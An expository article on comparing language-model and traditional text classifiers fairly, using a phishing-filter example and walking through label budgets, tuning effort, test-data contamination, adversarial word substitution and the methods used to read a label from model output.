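# Comparing language-model and traditional classifiers fairly under shared test conditions

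## The two kinds of classifier and what a shared test holds fixed

Text classification assigns a piece of text one of several labels fixed in advance. Newsrooms use it to sort articles by topic, companies to route support tickets, and mail providers to catch phishing, which is fraudulent email that imitates a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. The example throughout is a filter that marks each incoming email as phishing or legitimate.

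For decades engineers built email filters by fitting a model to emails that people had already labelled. Such a model is a traditional classifier, which learns one task from labelled examples and can output only that task's labels. With a large language model, an engineer can instead describe the two labels in words, supply the email and ask which label applies, without any labelled examples. Typed decision models have also been available since September 2026, when TypeSafe released a commercial model called Jev. They take an input and a list of options and return a probability for each option without generating text.

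To find out which kind of classifier is better, researchers usually test the models with a single harness, the shared code and rules that give every model the same items, collect its answers and score them. This is clearly better than comparing numbers from unrelated papers. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the harness holds fixed and what people want to conclude from it.

### Five ways to label one email

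Take an email with the text "We have suspended your mailbox. Verify your password within 24 hours."

The oldest of the five systems is a linear model on word counts. It ignores grammar and turns the email into a list of numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. A common weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's count in the email by the logarithm of its rarity in the training emails. If "verify" occurs once in the email and appears in one training email out of 100, its value is 1 × ln 100, or about 4.6. If "your" occurs twice but appears in 80% of training emails, its value is 2 × ln 1.25, or about 0.45. Logistic regression then multiplies each value by a weight learned from the labelled emails, adds the products and a constant to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). In an invented example, "verify" contributes 1.4, "suspended" 2.1, the other words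 nothing and the constant −1.5, so the score is 2.0 and the probability of phishing is 0.88. A word outside the vocabulary contributes nothing, which matters when attackers misspell words. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, trained a model of this kind, with up to 20,000 single words and two-word phrases, in under 90 seconds.

A fine-tuned encoder starts from a network that has already learned about language by predicting hidden words in a large body of text from the context on both sides, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. To label the email, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network computes a vector for each token that depends on all the others. A small label layer turns a summary vector into one score per label. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to each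 score and dividing each result by their sum, so scores of 2.1 for phishing and −0.4 for legitimate become 0.92 and 0.08. Fine-tuning adjusts the label layer and the pretrained network together on labelled emails. Ahmed and Pourmoafi fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact encoder, this way in two passes over 50,000 emails.

Engineers can do the same with a large language model. Such a model is normally a decoder, which computes each token's vector without using later tokens, and its output layer scores every possible next token. Only the last token's vector draws on the whole email, so the engineers replace the output layer with a label layer that takes that vector as input. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) describes a version with three small layers ending in two outputs, and restricts it to open-weight models because only the vendor can access a closed model's internal vectors. The procedure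 also changes the model. In the experiments of *CLSGen* (2026), training for classification alone eroded the ability to generate text, which was almost gone after the eleventh pass through the data. A score for the label-layer version is therefore poor evidence of how well the same model classifies when prompted.

Prompting a language model does not change its weights. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad, Khalid and colleagues (2026) sent three language models a message that described the task, listed the fields of an email and asked for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason, each on its own line. The model generates this reply one token at a time, running the network once per token, and a script then extracts the label and the confidence. The script needs a rule for handling replies that don't follow the requested format.

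A typed decision model does not need the script. According to *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), the caller sends a "state" (here the email), a question, and named options with their definitions, and the reply contains the chosen option, a probability for each option and a confidence score. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) represents the computation as a score for each option followed by a softmax, but Jev is a closed model, so outsiders observe only the resulting probabilities. The reply is always one of the permitted options, though it may be the wrong one. According to Tang and Zheng's *Typed Decision Models* (2026), this design differs from a traditional classifier in that the caller declares the options when making the request, so someone could add "newsletter" tomorrow without training anything.

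### What a model family bundles together

The five systems differ in at least five respects at once, but papers tend to report results by family ("transformers", "LLMs", "decision models"), as if the test compared families.

| System | Size | Pretraining | Trained on the task's labels | Output | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on word counts | Thousands of weights | None | Yes | Probability per label | Full |
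| Fine-tuned encoder | Commonly 100–300 million | General text | Yes | Probability per label | Full |
| Language model with label layer | Usually billions | General text, far more of it | Yes | Probability per label | Required |
| Prompted language model | Usually billions | The same, plus training to follow instructions | Usually no | Generated text | Not needed |
| Typed decision model | Up to 9 billion in several open models; undisclosed for Jev | General text in open models; undisclosed for Jev | Usually no | Probability per option | Open for some, closed for Jev |

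A gap between any two rows could come from any column in which they differ. Ahmed and Pourmoafi designed their study to attribute differences in robustness to model architecture, and they tested the linear model and DistilBERT on the same emails. But only DistilBERT was pretrained, and for hardware reasons it was trained on 50,000 emails, compared with 65,804 for the linear model. On ordinary test emails, the linear model scored 98.59% and DistilBERT 99.04%. On 275 manipulated emails, they scored 64.00% and 63.64%, a difference of one email. This near-tie does not show that architecture is irrelevant to robustness, because pretraining could have helped DistilBERT about as much as some other difference hurt it.

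A larger benchmark shows that models in the same family can perform very differently. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 datasets, with no labelled examples from the benchmark's tasks, and scored them by macro F1. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, and recall, the share of deserving items that get it; macro F1 averages this over the labels.) Two instruction-following language models of similar size, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.65 and 0.43. That gap is wider than the gaps between the best members of the four main families, which scored from 0.60 to 0.72. The top score came from an 8-billion-parameter reranker, a model built to score how relevant a document is to a query. It led the best of the encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another by 12 points, but those encoders have only about 300 million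 parameters. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of the same reranker scored 0.61, one point ahead of the best encoder. Most of the rerankers' apparent advantage over these encoders therefore disappears when the models are closer in size.

Tang and Zheng conclude that public evidence is not enough to separate the effects of scale, training data, training objective and architecture in TypeSafe's Jev.

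### The parts of a harness

A harness has six parts, and each can favour somebody.

A shared test first holds the items fixed. Malik and colleagues gave Jev and the three language models the same 1,500 records in the same order. The records left out the message text and included only the sender, the subject line, whether there was a link or an attachment, an urgency score, a count of spelling errors and the length. A word-count model would have had very few words to count, while a simple model fitted to the numerical fields might have done rather well. The study included neither, so its ranking can't be used to judge traditional classifiers.

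Instructions are another test condition, but only for models that accept them. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested prompted models on a set in which 10% of the emails were phishing. Their average F1 was 0.657 with a structured template and 0.793 with a plain request, a difference of 13.6 points. Malik and colleagues, using one template, found a gap of about 1.5 points between Jev and the best of their language models. The datasets differ, so these differences aren't directly comparable, but changing the prompt can evidently change a score by much more than the gap between two models in a ranking.

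The readout is the rule that turns raw output into a label or a probability. Scoring compares each classifier's labels with the true labels, using the same formula for all of them. A log records the time, tokens and fees for each decision. If one model runs locally and another runs behind a web service, only the second model's times include network delay.

The remaining part is the attack, if the comparison has one. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to the input that makes the classifier's answer wrong while the right answer stays the same: the phishing email still asks for the password, and the filter now passes it. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, gave a definition that later work still leans on. For a classifier *F* and a text *X*, the altered text *X*′ must satisfy

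F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε,

where Sim measures similarity of meaning and ε is the lowest similarity allowed. Without the second condition the exercise would be trivial, since anyone can change a filter's verdict by replacing the email with a different one.

Their program, TextFooler, worked without access to the model's internals. It submitted texts and used the predicted labels and confidence scores to estimate which words most affected each prediction. It then replaced those words with close synonyms until the label changed. On short film reviews, it cut the accuracy of BERT, then a state-of-the-art encoder, from 86.0% to 11.5% by altering about 17% of the words. Accuracy also fell for two older kinds of neural network, from 78.0% to 2.8% for a convolutional network and from 80.7% to 3.1% for a recurrent one. Human judges mostly assigned the original labels to samples of the altered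 texts.

A shared test can hold fixed either the attack procedure or the attacked text, and these are different experiments. TextFooler generated new altered texts for each target model. Ahmed and Pourmoafi gave both models the same 275 emails, which earlier researchers had prepared partly with TextFooler.

Classifiers tested on "the same text" may still receive different input. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Jev with language models and purpose-built safety classifiers. They state that they held the attacker's content fixed, but not the bytes. Jev received each string unchanged as its state, while the language models received it between tags, after a system prompt that restated Jev's questions. The safety classifiers return a single label, so they could be used only for tasks that call for one yes-or-no decision. I see no way for a harness to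 avoid such adaptations when the interfaces differ, but it can make them explicit.

### Three questions, with different controls

Someone who asks whether a language model or a traditional classifier is better at catching phishing may have any of three questions in mind.

One question is which component causes the difference. To answer it, the experimenter changes one component and keeps everything else the same. Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, did this with a single linear model that sorted 231 emails from one person's inbox by type. On the same divisions of the data, the model was right 74% of the time with the sender's name among its inputs and 70% without it, so the sender's name is the natural explanation for the four-point difference (about nine emails). Yu and Yao, in a study that Tang and Zheng review, tested whether a dedicated typed output layer improves accuracy on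 questions about images. They matched the underlying model, the data and the training budget, and both the typed layer and the ordinary one scored 0.761. Comparing Jev with a chatbot could not have isolated the effect of the output layer in this way.

It is hard to isolate a single difference between classifiers. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared decoder models with an attached label layer to decoder models trained to generate the label. On tasks with one label per text, the label layer did at least as well with at most 25 million trainable parameters. Generation became competitive on tasks with several labels per text, but needed at least 100 million. The two approaches therefore differed in the number of trainable parameters as well as the form of the output.

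A second question is which method performs better with equal resources. Here the components can differ in any way. The experimenter fixes the labelled examples, tuning effort, computation or money available to each side, and each side uses them in the way that suits it. With 200 labelled emails, one team fits a linear model, and another puts a few of them into a prompt and uses the rest to choose its wording. Identical treatment is the wrong control for this question. Malik and colleagues used one prompt template for all three language models without adapting it to any of them, and they rightly describe the scores as baselines that do not establish what each model could achieve. Aarab's benchmark does equalise one resource by allowing no task examples, but this excludes traditional classifiers, which need them for training.

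A mail administrator usually wants to know which complete system, including its thresholds and fallback rules, does better on the real stream of email. A test of this needs a realistic mix of emails, but it doesn't need equal training data if the organisation has 50,000 labelled emails that one of the products cannot use. Ahmed and Pourmoafi imagine an organisation that receives 50,000 emails a day, 2% of them phishing. On clean test data, their linear model recognised 98.43% of legitimate emails and DistilBERT recognised 99.32%. If those rates held, the 49,000 legitimate emails would produce about 770 false alarms a day with the linear model and 330 with DistilBERT. On a test set that was about half phishing, the two models' overall accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point.

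In Lucca's results, the ranking of the classifiers depends on what is measured. His linear model, trained on about 200 labels, had the highest accuracy of eleven systems on every field he measured, though on each field at least one hosted model was statistically indistinguishable from it. He then combined the fields to determine what the email agent would do with each message. Among emails that needed a reply or a follow-up task, the agent wrongly ignored 18% with the linear model and 4% with the best generative model. Setting the linear model's threshold according to how serious it is to miss an email reduced the 18% to 10% without changing the trained model.

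## Equal preparation: labelled examples, tuning effort and earlier exposure to the test data

A shared test harness controls conditions only once the test begins. By then, people have already prepared each classifier, often in very different ways, so a ranking may reflect the preparation more than the method. Three parts of the preparation can in principle be made equal: labelled examples, tuning effort and earlier exposure to the test data.

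The label budget is the total number of labelled examples a method may use for training, prompting, calibration and selection. Tuning effort covers the training settings or prompts that someone tries when choosing among versions of a method, and the computation and working hours this takes. Prior exposure is anything in a model's earlier training that bears on the test. Much of it is legitimate. For example, a model that has learned from the web that banks don't ask for passwords by email may use that knowledge in a phishing test. But if the training data included the test emails or their labels, the test is contaminated, and the score is no longer good evidence of how the model will do on new emails.

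### Zero-shot against fully trained

A common design compares a classifier trained on a full training set with a "zero-shot" language model, which receives instructions but no labelled examples. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026), a guide for political scientists, includes such a comparison. The models sorted descriptions of terrorist incidents into nine attack types, such as bombing, kidnapping and hijacking. An incident can have several types, so a model made a yes-or-no decision on each type and got credit only if all nine were right.

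Meher's own encoder was trained on 170,623 labelled incidents from before 2017. Six prompted language models received a list of the nine incident types and the incident's description. On 2,000 later incidents, the best of the six, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 65.9%. The three fine-tuned models scored between 72.9% and 79.7%.

Training on the task's labels probably accounts for much more of this result than the choice between traditional classifiers and language models. The weakest fine-tuned model, ConflLlama, is itself a language model with 8 billion parameters, built from Meta's Llama. It scored over 41 points higher than a Llama 3.1 model of the same size prompted without examples, which scored 31.3%. The two may differ in more than the fine-tuning, so they aren't a controlled pair, but the gap between them is much larger than the seven points between ConflLlama and the best prompted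 model.

Meher says the comparison does not show that commercial language models are inherently incapable of the task, and expects that better prompts, labelled examples or retrieved documents would improve them. Meher argues, though, that such work could take weeks, by which time the researcher might as well have fine-tuned a model. This may be right, but the experiment did not measure tuning effort. It compared the combination of 170,000 labels and a training run with a single untuned prompt.

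### Replacing the predictors of 24 papers

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, made this kind of comparison across many tasks, then equalised the labels on some of them. They screened 18,201 papers published at four computational-linguistics conferences between January 2024 and September 2026, and picked 24 before seeing any model output. In each paper, they replaced the predictor (the component that produces the label, score or ranking) with TypeSafe's Jev and kept the original data split, label definitions and metric. This yielded 46 English test sets from 23 of the papers.

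Each task had one question for Jev, which quoted the paper's label definitions word for word. Where the original predictor had worked from label names alone, Jev also received only the names. Jev saw no labelled examples, and nothing was tuned on test labels. A predictor counted as replaced if Jev scored no more than 0.5 points below the published method, so Jev needed at least 90.3 to replace a predictor with a published score of 90.8.

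Jev did well enough to replace the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. On another 17 it fell short of that method but kept up with the paper's prompted language model or, where the paper had none, reached at least 80% of the published score. On the remaining 17 it also missed this lower standard. The results are less favourable under significance tests, which check whether a difference exceeds chance, with Jev above the published method on 8 test sets and below it on 30.

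Jev replaced 12 of the 46 published methods, including all eight that had not learned from the paper's own labels. It replaced only four of the 38 that had. Two of those four had used only a handful of examples to tune a prompt. The other two had trained on the full training data, and Jev's margins over them were 0.0 and 0.6 points. A prompt alone therefore almost never matched a method that had learned from a full set of the task's labels.

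The number of possible answers also mattered. Jev replaced five of the six predictors that choose between two labels, but none of the five that choose among more than 300. The figure of "about a quarter" may not hold for other papers, because Šuppa and Kopčan chose the 24 by hand and included 15 that they expected to be hard.

### Rules that the label names leave out

Labelled examples show how the people who labelled the data separated the categories. A prompt can convey the same distinction only if somebody has written it down. For example, a company's security team might send staff fake phishing emails as an exercise and file them as legitimate. A traditional classifier trained on the company's archive can learn this rule from the examples. A language model given only a definition of "phishing" will flag all of these emails, which is correct under the ordinary meaning of the word.

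Jev scored below the published method on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan concluded that unstated conventions like these were the main cause on 18 of them. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Of the 900 test posts, 150 carry the label. Jev assigned it to 85, apparently because it took the label literally. Typed decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft also scored below the published method on every one of the 18 sets that the researchers ran them on, so the problem does not seem unique to Jev.

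The attribution is less certain than the scores, because a language model drafted the list of causes and one of the researchers checked it, keeping the draft's main cause in 27 of 34 cases. The researchers also tested the attribution more directly. They took 65 sentences that state a convention from questions that an automatic search had improved, and added them to the original questions. Scores rose by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), compared with 14.4 points for the complete improved questions. Stating the conventions therefore helps, but most of what the labels contributed came in some other form.

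Lucca's inbox study has a clearer case of missing information, in a task that involved assigning emails to the owner's projects. On 352 emails, the hosted typed decision model Nimble v4-max was right 28% of the time when it received only the project names, and 68% with a one-line description of each project. The linear model, which had learned from other emails in the same inbox, was right 76% of the time. The owner's 18 short descriptions therefore reduced the gap between the two models from 48 points to 8.

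### The same labels for both sides

For the equal-label experiment, Šuppa and Kopčan took 13 configurations from 11 of the test sets (one set of student essays supplies three, because it has three separate marking scales). Each method received 500 labelled training examples and a labelled validation set. To put different metrics on one scale, they calculated the share of the gap that each method closed:

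(score − Jev's score from a prompt alone) / (published score − Jev's score from a prompt alone).

On a dataset of stances in social-media posts, the prompt alone scored 60.7 and the published method scored 81.2, a gap of 20.5 points. Jev with improved questions scored 77.0, closing about 80% of the gap. An encoder fine-tuned on the same labels scored 69.8, closing 44%.

| Preparation | Labels used | Median share of gap closed | Reached published score (of 13) |
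|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, prompt alone | None | 0% | 0 |
| Jev with calibration | 400 | 23% | 0 |
| Jev with calibration and optimised questions | 500 plus validation | 72% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 500 plus validation | 59% | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 500 plus validation | 97% | 6 |
| Published method | Full training set | 100% | 13 |

Calibration here leaves the question alone and adjusts Jev's probabilities, for instance by raising those of a class it chooses too rarely.

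The optimised questions come from a search in which a language model writes variants of the question and Jev answers each variant for 400 labelled examples. For each variant, the program fits a small logistic regression that predicts the true label from Jev's answers, then scores the variant by how well the regression does on held-out examples. In each of four rounds, the language model receives the four best questions and the eight worst errors and proposes 20 new variants, some of which show Jev labelled examples similar to the input. Finally, the program combines the best questions and tests the combinations on the validation set. Jev's weights never change, but the finished system contains a trained linear model, so it is no longer clearly a language-model classifier or a traditional one.

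LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a large model with less computing power and memory. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to selected weight matrices, writing each correction as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16 (the shorter dimension of the thin matrices), this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

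With equal labels, the best classifier was a language model and the best preparation was fine-tuning. These results are compatible because a language model can be fine-tuned. The difference between 72% and 59% deserves less weight because it compares medians across a varied set of tasks. In a paired analysis that excluded one dataset on which encoder training was unstable, the optimised questions and the encoder were equivalent to within two points.

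Meher's expectation that prompt tuning would take weeks also looks dated here, since a search took a median of 11 minutes, not counting the time Šuppa and Kopčan spent developing the search.

### How many labels it takes to catch up

Five hundred labels is an arbitrary number. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) instead varied the number and looked for the point at which a trained model overtakes Jev. Using five public datasets, they trained three kinds of model on subsets of 100 or more labels: the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large, a linear model on word counts, and the language model Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision during training.

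At each budget, they trained the model on several random subsets and calculated the average difference in macro F1 between the trained model and Jev, with a 95% interval. The crossover is the smallest budget at which the whole interval is above zero. In the table, "100–250" means that the model was not clearly ahead with 100 labels but was with 250.

| Dataset | Labels to choose from | DeBERTa | Word counts | Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA |
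|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 100–250 | 500–1,000 | At most 100 |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 250–500 | Not reached | At most 100 |
| TREC-6 (question type) | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | Not reached | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (home-assistant requests) | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | Not reached | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 150 | Not reached | Not reached | 500–2,500 |

So the number of labels a traditional classifier needs varies by task. A few hundred are enough for DeBERTa on hate speech. On CLINC150, DeBERTa scored only 0.4 points higher than Jev with the full set of 14,939 labels, and the interval for the difference included zero.

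Iqbal and colleagues suggest two reasons, which their data cannot separate. The first is that a fixed number of labels is divided among the classes, so 2,500 labels are about 833 per class on a three-class task and 17 per class on CLINC150. With only 100 labels, a third of the CLINC150 classes had no training example, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev. The second is that Jev is much harder to match on some tasks. Its macro F1 was 0.978 on CLINC150 and 0.514 on HateXplain. Differences in labelling conventions may well contribute to the low HateXplain score. Annotators marked 31% of HateXplain's development posts as hate speech, while Jev and two open typed decision models gave that label an average probability between 44% and 58%, which suggests that the models and the annotators differ on what counts as hate speech.

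In the two assistant datasets, each request came with a list of only about 20 options, which always included the right one. Iqbal and colleagues fixed these groups of options in advance to avoid leaking the answer. When they built each list from the right answer and its closest neighbours, a program that saw only the list could pick out the answer for 97.6% of CLINC150 items. The fixed groups remove that leak, but the curves still cover only the choice within the correct group. Sorting requests into all 150 categories would also require choosing the group.

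### Changing only the training

The same study comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of labels, because it compares models built on the same pretrained network, or backbone. Iqbal and colleagues tested an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B, a version fine-tuned on the task, and Tev1-4B, a typed decision model whose developers trained the same network on decisions in general. All three used the same prompt and readout. With 500 task labels, the fine-tuned version scored 3 to 22 macro-F1 points above the unmodified one and 0.7 to 18 points above Tev1-4B, depending on the dataset.

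General training on decisions had less predictable effects. Nimble-9B is Qwen3.5-9B plus a LoRA adapter trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. The adapter raised macro F1 by 0.7 points on CLINC150 but lowered it by 12 points on financial sentiment, mainly because Nimble-9B labelled 285 of the 565 neutral sentences as positive, compared with 159 for Qwen3.5-9B. Annotators had labelled these sentences from an investor's point of view. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples may have reflected a different idea of good news, but they could not test this.

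Tev1-4B appeared to do the opposite on the same dataset, beating its backbone, Qwen3.5-4B, by 10 points. But both models were prompted in the format Tev1-4B was trained on. When Iqbal and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B the sentences in two ordinary formats, its score rose from 63.5 to 73.1 and 72.2. With each model in its best format, the difference was only 0.4 points. Almost all of the original gap came from using the same prompt for both models, which had seemed the fair choice.

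### Conventional models with very few examples

The tests on Lucca's inbox and in a study of hospital patients both compare language models with conventional models trained on small samples, but their results support different conclusions.

In the inbox, the linear model, trained on roughly 200 labels, averaged 77% accuracy on message type over five splits of the data, while the best zero-shot model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, scored 74%. Lucca also tried to narrow the difference in labels by putting three examples of each type into the prompt. Gemma went from 74% to 73%, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained one point. Language models don't automatically benefit from a few examples, at least not in this form. Accuracy doesn't show that the linear model never predicted "offer" or "spam", which had five and three emails in the whole collection.

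The reference labels could favour systems that resemble the two models used in the first round of labelling. These models proposed a type for each email, and the owner confirmed or corrected it, keeping 110 of 115 proposals. People who start from a suggestion tend to accept borderline ones. Two annotators later labelled 60 emails without seeing any proposals and mostly agreed with the owner about type, which eases this concern for the type field.

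In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) used tables of patient data to predict death from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer and the subtype of acute leukaemia from 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients. The conventional models included logistic regression, random forests and two networks pretrained on synthetic tables. The language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, received the data as text, with the same labelled patients as examples in the prompt. Bigan and Dufour repeated the training with nine separate samples of patients and used 400 test patients each time.

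With 10 patients, both language models beat every conventional model on all three tasks, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. With 10 examples they did about as well as the conventional models did with 50. (The two researchers hold shares in TinyPred, a company that develops predictive models.)

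Bigan and Dufour then removed the context by replacing the names of measurements with codes such as C0 and C1, rescaling the values and calling the outcomes 0 and 1. The language models dropped to the level of the conventional ones, so their advantage had come from medical knowledge acquired before the experiment. That knowledge is a good reason for a doctor who has data on ten patients to use the language model. The second version of the experiment is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know which method learns better from ten examples.

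Two differences could plausibly explain why prior knowledge gave an advantage with the patients but not with the emails. There were only ten patients, compared with 200 emails, and the medical literature explains what a high lactate level means but doesn't cover one person's filing habits. Nobody has tested both kinds of task at matched sample sizes.

### Tuning effort and the labels spent on it

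Suppose a linear model scores 80 whatever its settings, while an encoder scores 85 with one setting in five and 70 with the rest. A researcher who tries one random setting of the encoder can expect a score of 73 and will usually declare the linear model better. One who tries ten has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of finding a good setting, and an expected best score of 83.4. The two will usually reach opposite conclusions, even though both report their results honestly. Dodge and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that such comparisons depend on the tuning budget.

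Tuning can change a score substantially. Iqbal and colleagues first trained DeBERTa on a fixed schedule. In a rerun, they stopped training when performance on held-out examples stopped improving, and they changed the permitted number of steps. On CLINC150 with 1,000 labels, the score rose from 51.5 to 77.4, even though the model trained on only 800 of those labels in the rerun. The method used to tune a prompt can also make a large difference. Using the same model and labelled data, Šuppa and Kopčan compared their own prompt search with two versions of GEPA, a standard prompt optimiser, on eight configurations. The GEPA versions closed 35% and 40% of the gap, and their own search closed 72%.

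They developed that search over several rounds on those same eight configurations, checking the test scores as they went, which they disclose. They then ran the finished search on five further datasets chosen by a fixed rule, and the median was again 72%. They tuned the encoder and LoRA models only lightly, so the figures for those models are more likely too low than too high. The unequal effort therefore probably disadvantaged the method that ranked first.

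Tuning also uses labels, which papers often leave out of the headline number. If someone writes eight prompts and keeps the one that does best on 1,000 labelled emails, the method has used 1,000 labels, even though the winning prompt may contain no examples. Šuppa and Kopčan state that the "500 labels" in their experiment were 876 to 1,500 once the validation set is included. All the methods they compared had the same allowance, so the ranking is unaffected, but someone planning to label 500 emails in total should expect worse results than those reported.

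In the label-budget curves, only DeBERTa had labels beyond the stated budget. Iqbal and colleagues used the full development set to choose its learning rate and stopping point at every budget. On hate speech, the "100 to 250 labels" therefore exclude 1,921 labels that were used to select the model but not to train it. Perez and colleagues had warned in 2021 that results with few examples look too good when a large labelled set is used for selection.

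The rerun fixed this by splitting each budget, with 80% for training and 20% for selection. On financial sentiment with 100 labels, DeBERTa's score fell from 64.3 to 51.0, but every crossover interval for DeBERTa and the word-count model stayed the same. The fine-tuned Qwen model, which had barely overtaken Jev on CLINC150, now only matched it. Small selection sets are also a problem, because with 20 examples a single email changes the measured accuracy by five points. Bigan and Dufour faced an extreme form of this problem with their conventional models. They tuned each model strictly within its training patients, which is fair, but a sample of ten sometimes contained only one patient with the outcome, and holding that patient out left very little to tune on.

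### Contamination

Traditional classifiers can be exposed to test data too. In the first version of the inbox study, Lucca split emails at random between the training and test sets, and 11 of 92 threads had emails in both. Four test emails had a near-duplicate in the training data. He fixed this by keeping each thread within one set. Researchers have the examples used to train a traditional classifier and can check them for such overlaps, but this doesn't extend to the text used to pretrain an encoder.

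Outsiders usually can't inspect a language model's training data, but they can sometimes establish earlier exposure to the test data because a developer discloses it. A later release of Nimble, whose training data include public TREC questions, scored 0.963 on TREC-6, while the release that Iqbal and colleagues used in their main comparison scored 0.872. DeBERTa scored 0.971 after training on the full dataset. Calling the later Nimble release's score "zero-shot" would be misleading, even if its prompt contained no examples.

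Other signs are harder to interpret. Cloudflare's typed decision model Clef did much better than Jev on several test sets derived from two datasets, BANKING77 and CLINC150. Clef's developers report results on both datasets, so they may have trained it on related material, or they may have built a better model. Šuppa and Kopčan note the coincidence but did not test any model for contamination.

Overlap between two datasets can also wrongly suggest memorisation. Of HWU64's 1,076 test sentences, 614 also appear in MASSIVE, another public collection. When Iqbal and colleagues removed those sentences, all the language models' scores fell. The scores of the traditional classifiers, which served as a control, fell too, even though the researchers had removed every duplicate of a test sentence from the classifiers' training data. The remaining sentences may just be harder.

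For closed models, the most useful check for earlier exposure is to compare dates. Bigan and Dufour chose datasets that appeared after the language models' stated knowledge cutoffs, which were October 2023 for GPT-4o and December 2023 for the Llama model. The margin is narrow, since the earliest dataset came out in January 2024, and the argument relies on the developers' own statements. The date check is still needed because removing the context cannot separate memorisation from medical knowledge. Coded names and rescaled values would prevent a model from recognising a memorised patient and also from applying medical knowledge. Private data such as Lucca's inbox provide similar protection, but nobody else can rerun the test.

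A tester can also give a language model the first half of a test item and ask for the rest. An exact continuation is strong evidence of earlier exposure, but a failure proves little because a model can benefit from data it can't reproduce. This check can't be used on Jev, which doesn't generate text, and TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's training data.

When contamination can't be ruled out, it helps to know that it would normally raise the score of the model that had seen the test data. The terrorism database that Meher used is public and ends in 2020, so the prompted models could have seen it, but that would not explain why they lost. Contamination is a more serious concern for Jev's near-perfect score on CLINC150, a public dataset from 2019. If Jev's training included those requests, DeBERTa could need far fewer labels to overtake it on new requests than the curve suggests.

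## How each model's answer is read and turned into a label

A model's score depends partly on its readout, the method used to turn its output into a label, so preparing models equally does not guarantee that they are scored equally. Most language models allow several readouts, and switching between them can change measured accuracy by more than 20 points with the same weights.

### Four ways to read an answer

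For a label layer, the readout is the softmax, here with a temperature T added:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The score of label *i* is zᵢ, and the temperature T is 1 by default. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together but does not change which label is most probable. Some typed decision models also use this formula, computing each option's score at a marker token beside it.

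A prompted language model has no label layer, but the harness can compute how likely each label is as a continuation of the prompt. If a label has several tokens, its likelihood is the product of their probabilities. This creates a length problem, since every extra token multiplies the product by a number of at most one, so long labels tend to lose. The usual correction divides the logarithm by the number of tokens |oᵢ| in label oᵢ before normalising over the labels:

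ℓᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) log P(oᵢ | prompt), pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

Here exp(ℓᵢ) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The correction can overshoot because, after the first piece of an unusual word, the remaining pieces are often almost certain and raise the mean without adding information about the email.

Short keys avoid most of this problem. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, named the options o1, o2 and so on, and described each option next to its key. ("System One" is TypeSafe's term for typed decision models.) They summed the log probabilities of the key's tokens and of the token that closes the answer field. Without that closing token, the total for o1 could also include the probability of o15.

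The harness can instead ask the model to write a probability for each label in its reply. The model generates these values as ordinary text, so they may not be valid probabilities. Of 10,004 answers from the language model Qwen3-14B, 4,601 contained values that did not sum to one, mostly because the model had used percentages. Rafe and Das's parser set negative values to zero, rescaled the rest and chose the label with the highest value. It ignored the label the model gave as its answer, so the recorded label could differ from that answer.

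The last readout gets a label by matching the model's generated text against the allowed label names. It gives no probability unless the harness requests one separately.

### One email, four readouts

This example uses the email about the suspended mailbox again, with invented numbers. The word "phishing" is two tokens, and "legitimate" is one.

| Readout | Output | Probability of phishing | Label |
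|---|---|---|---|
| Label layer | Scores of 2.1 and −0.4 | 0.92 | Phishing |
| Label likelihood, uncorrected | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 for "phishing"; 0.40 for "legitimate" | 0.42 | Legitimate |
| Label likelihood, corrected for length | Geometric means of 0.53 and 0.40 | 0.57 | Phishing |
| Stated probabilities | 0.85 for phishing, 0.25 for legitimate | 0.77 after rescaling | Phishing |
| Parsed text | "This is not a legitimate notice. It is phishing." | None | Legitimate, if the script takes the first label name it finds |

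The label layer needs training, while all the other rows could come from one set of weights, so the label layer's answer may differ for that reason alone.

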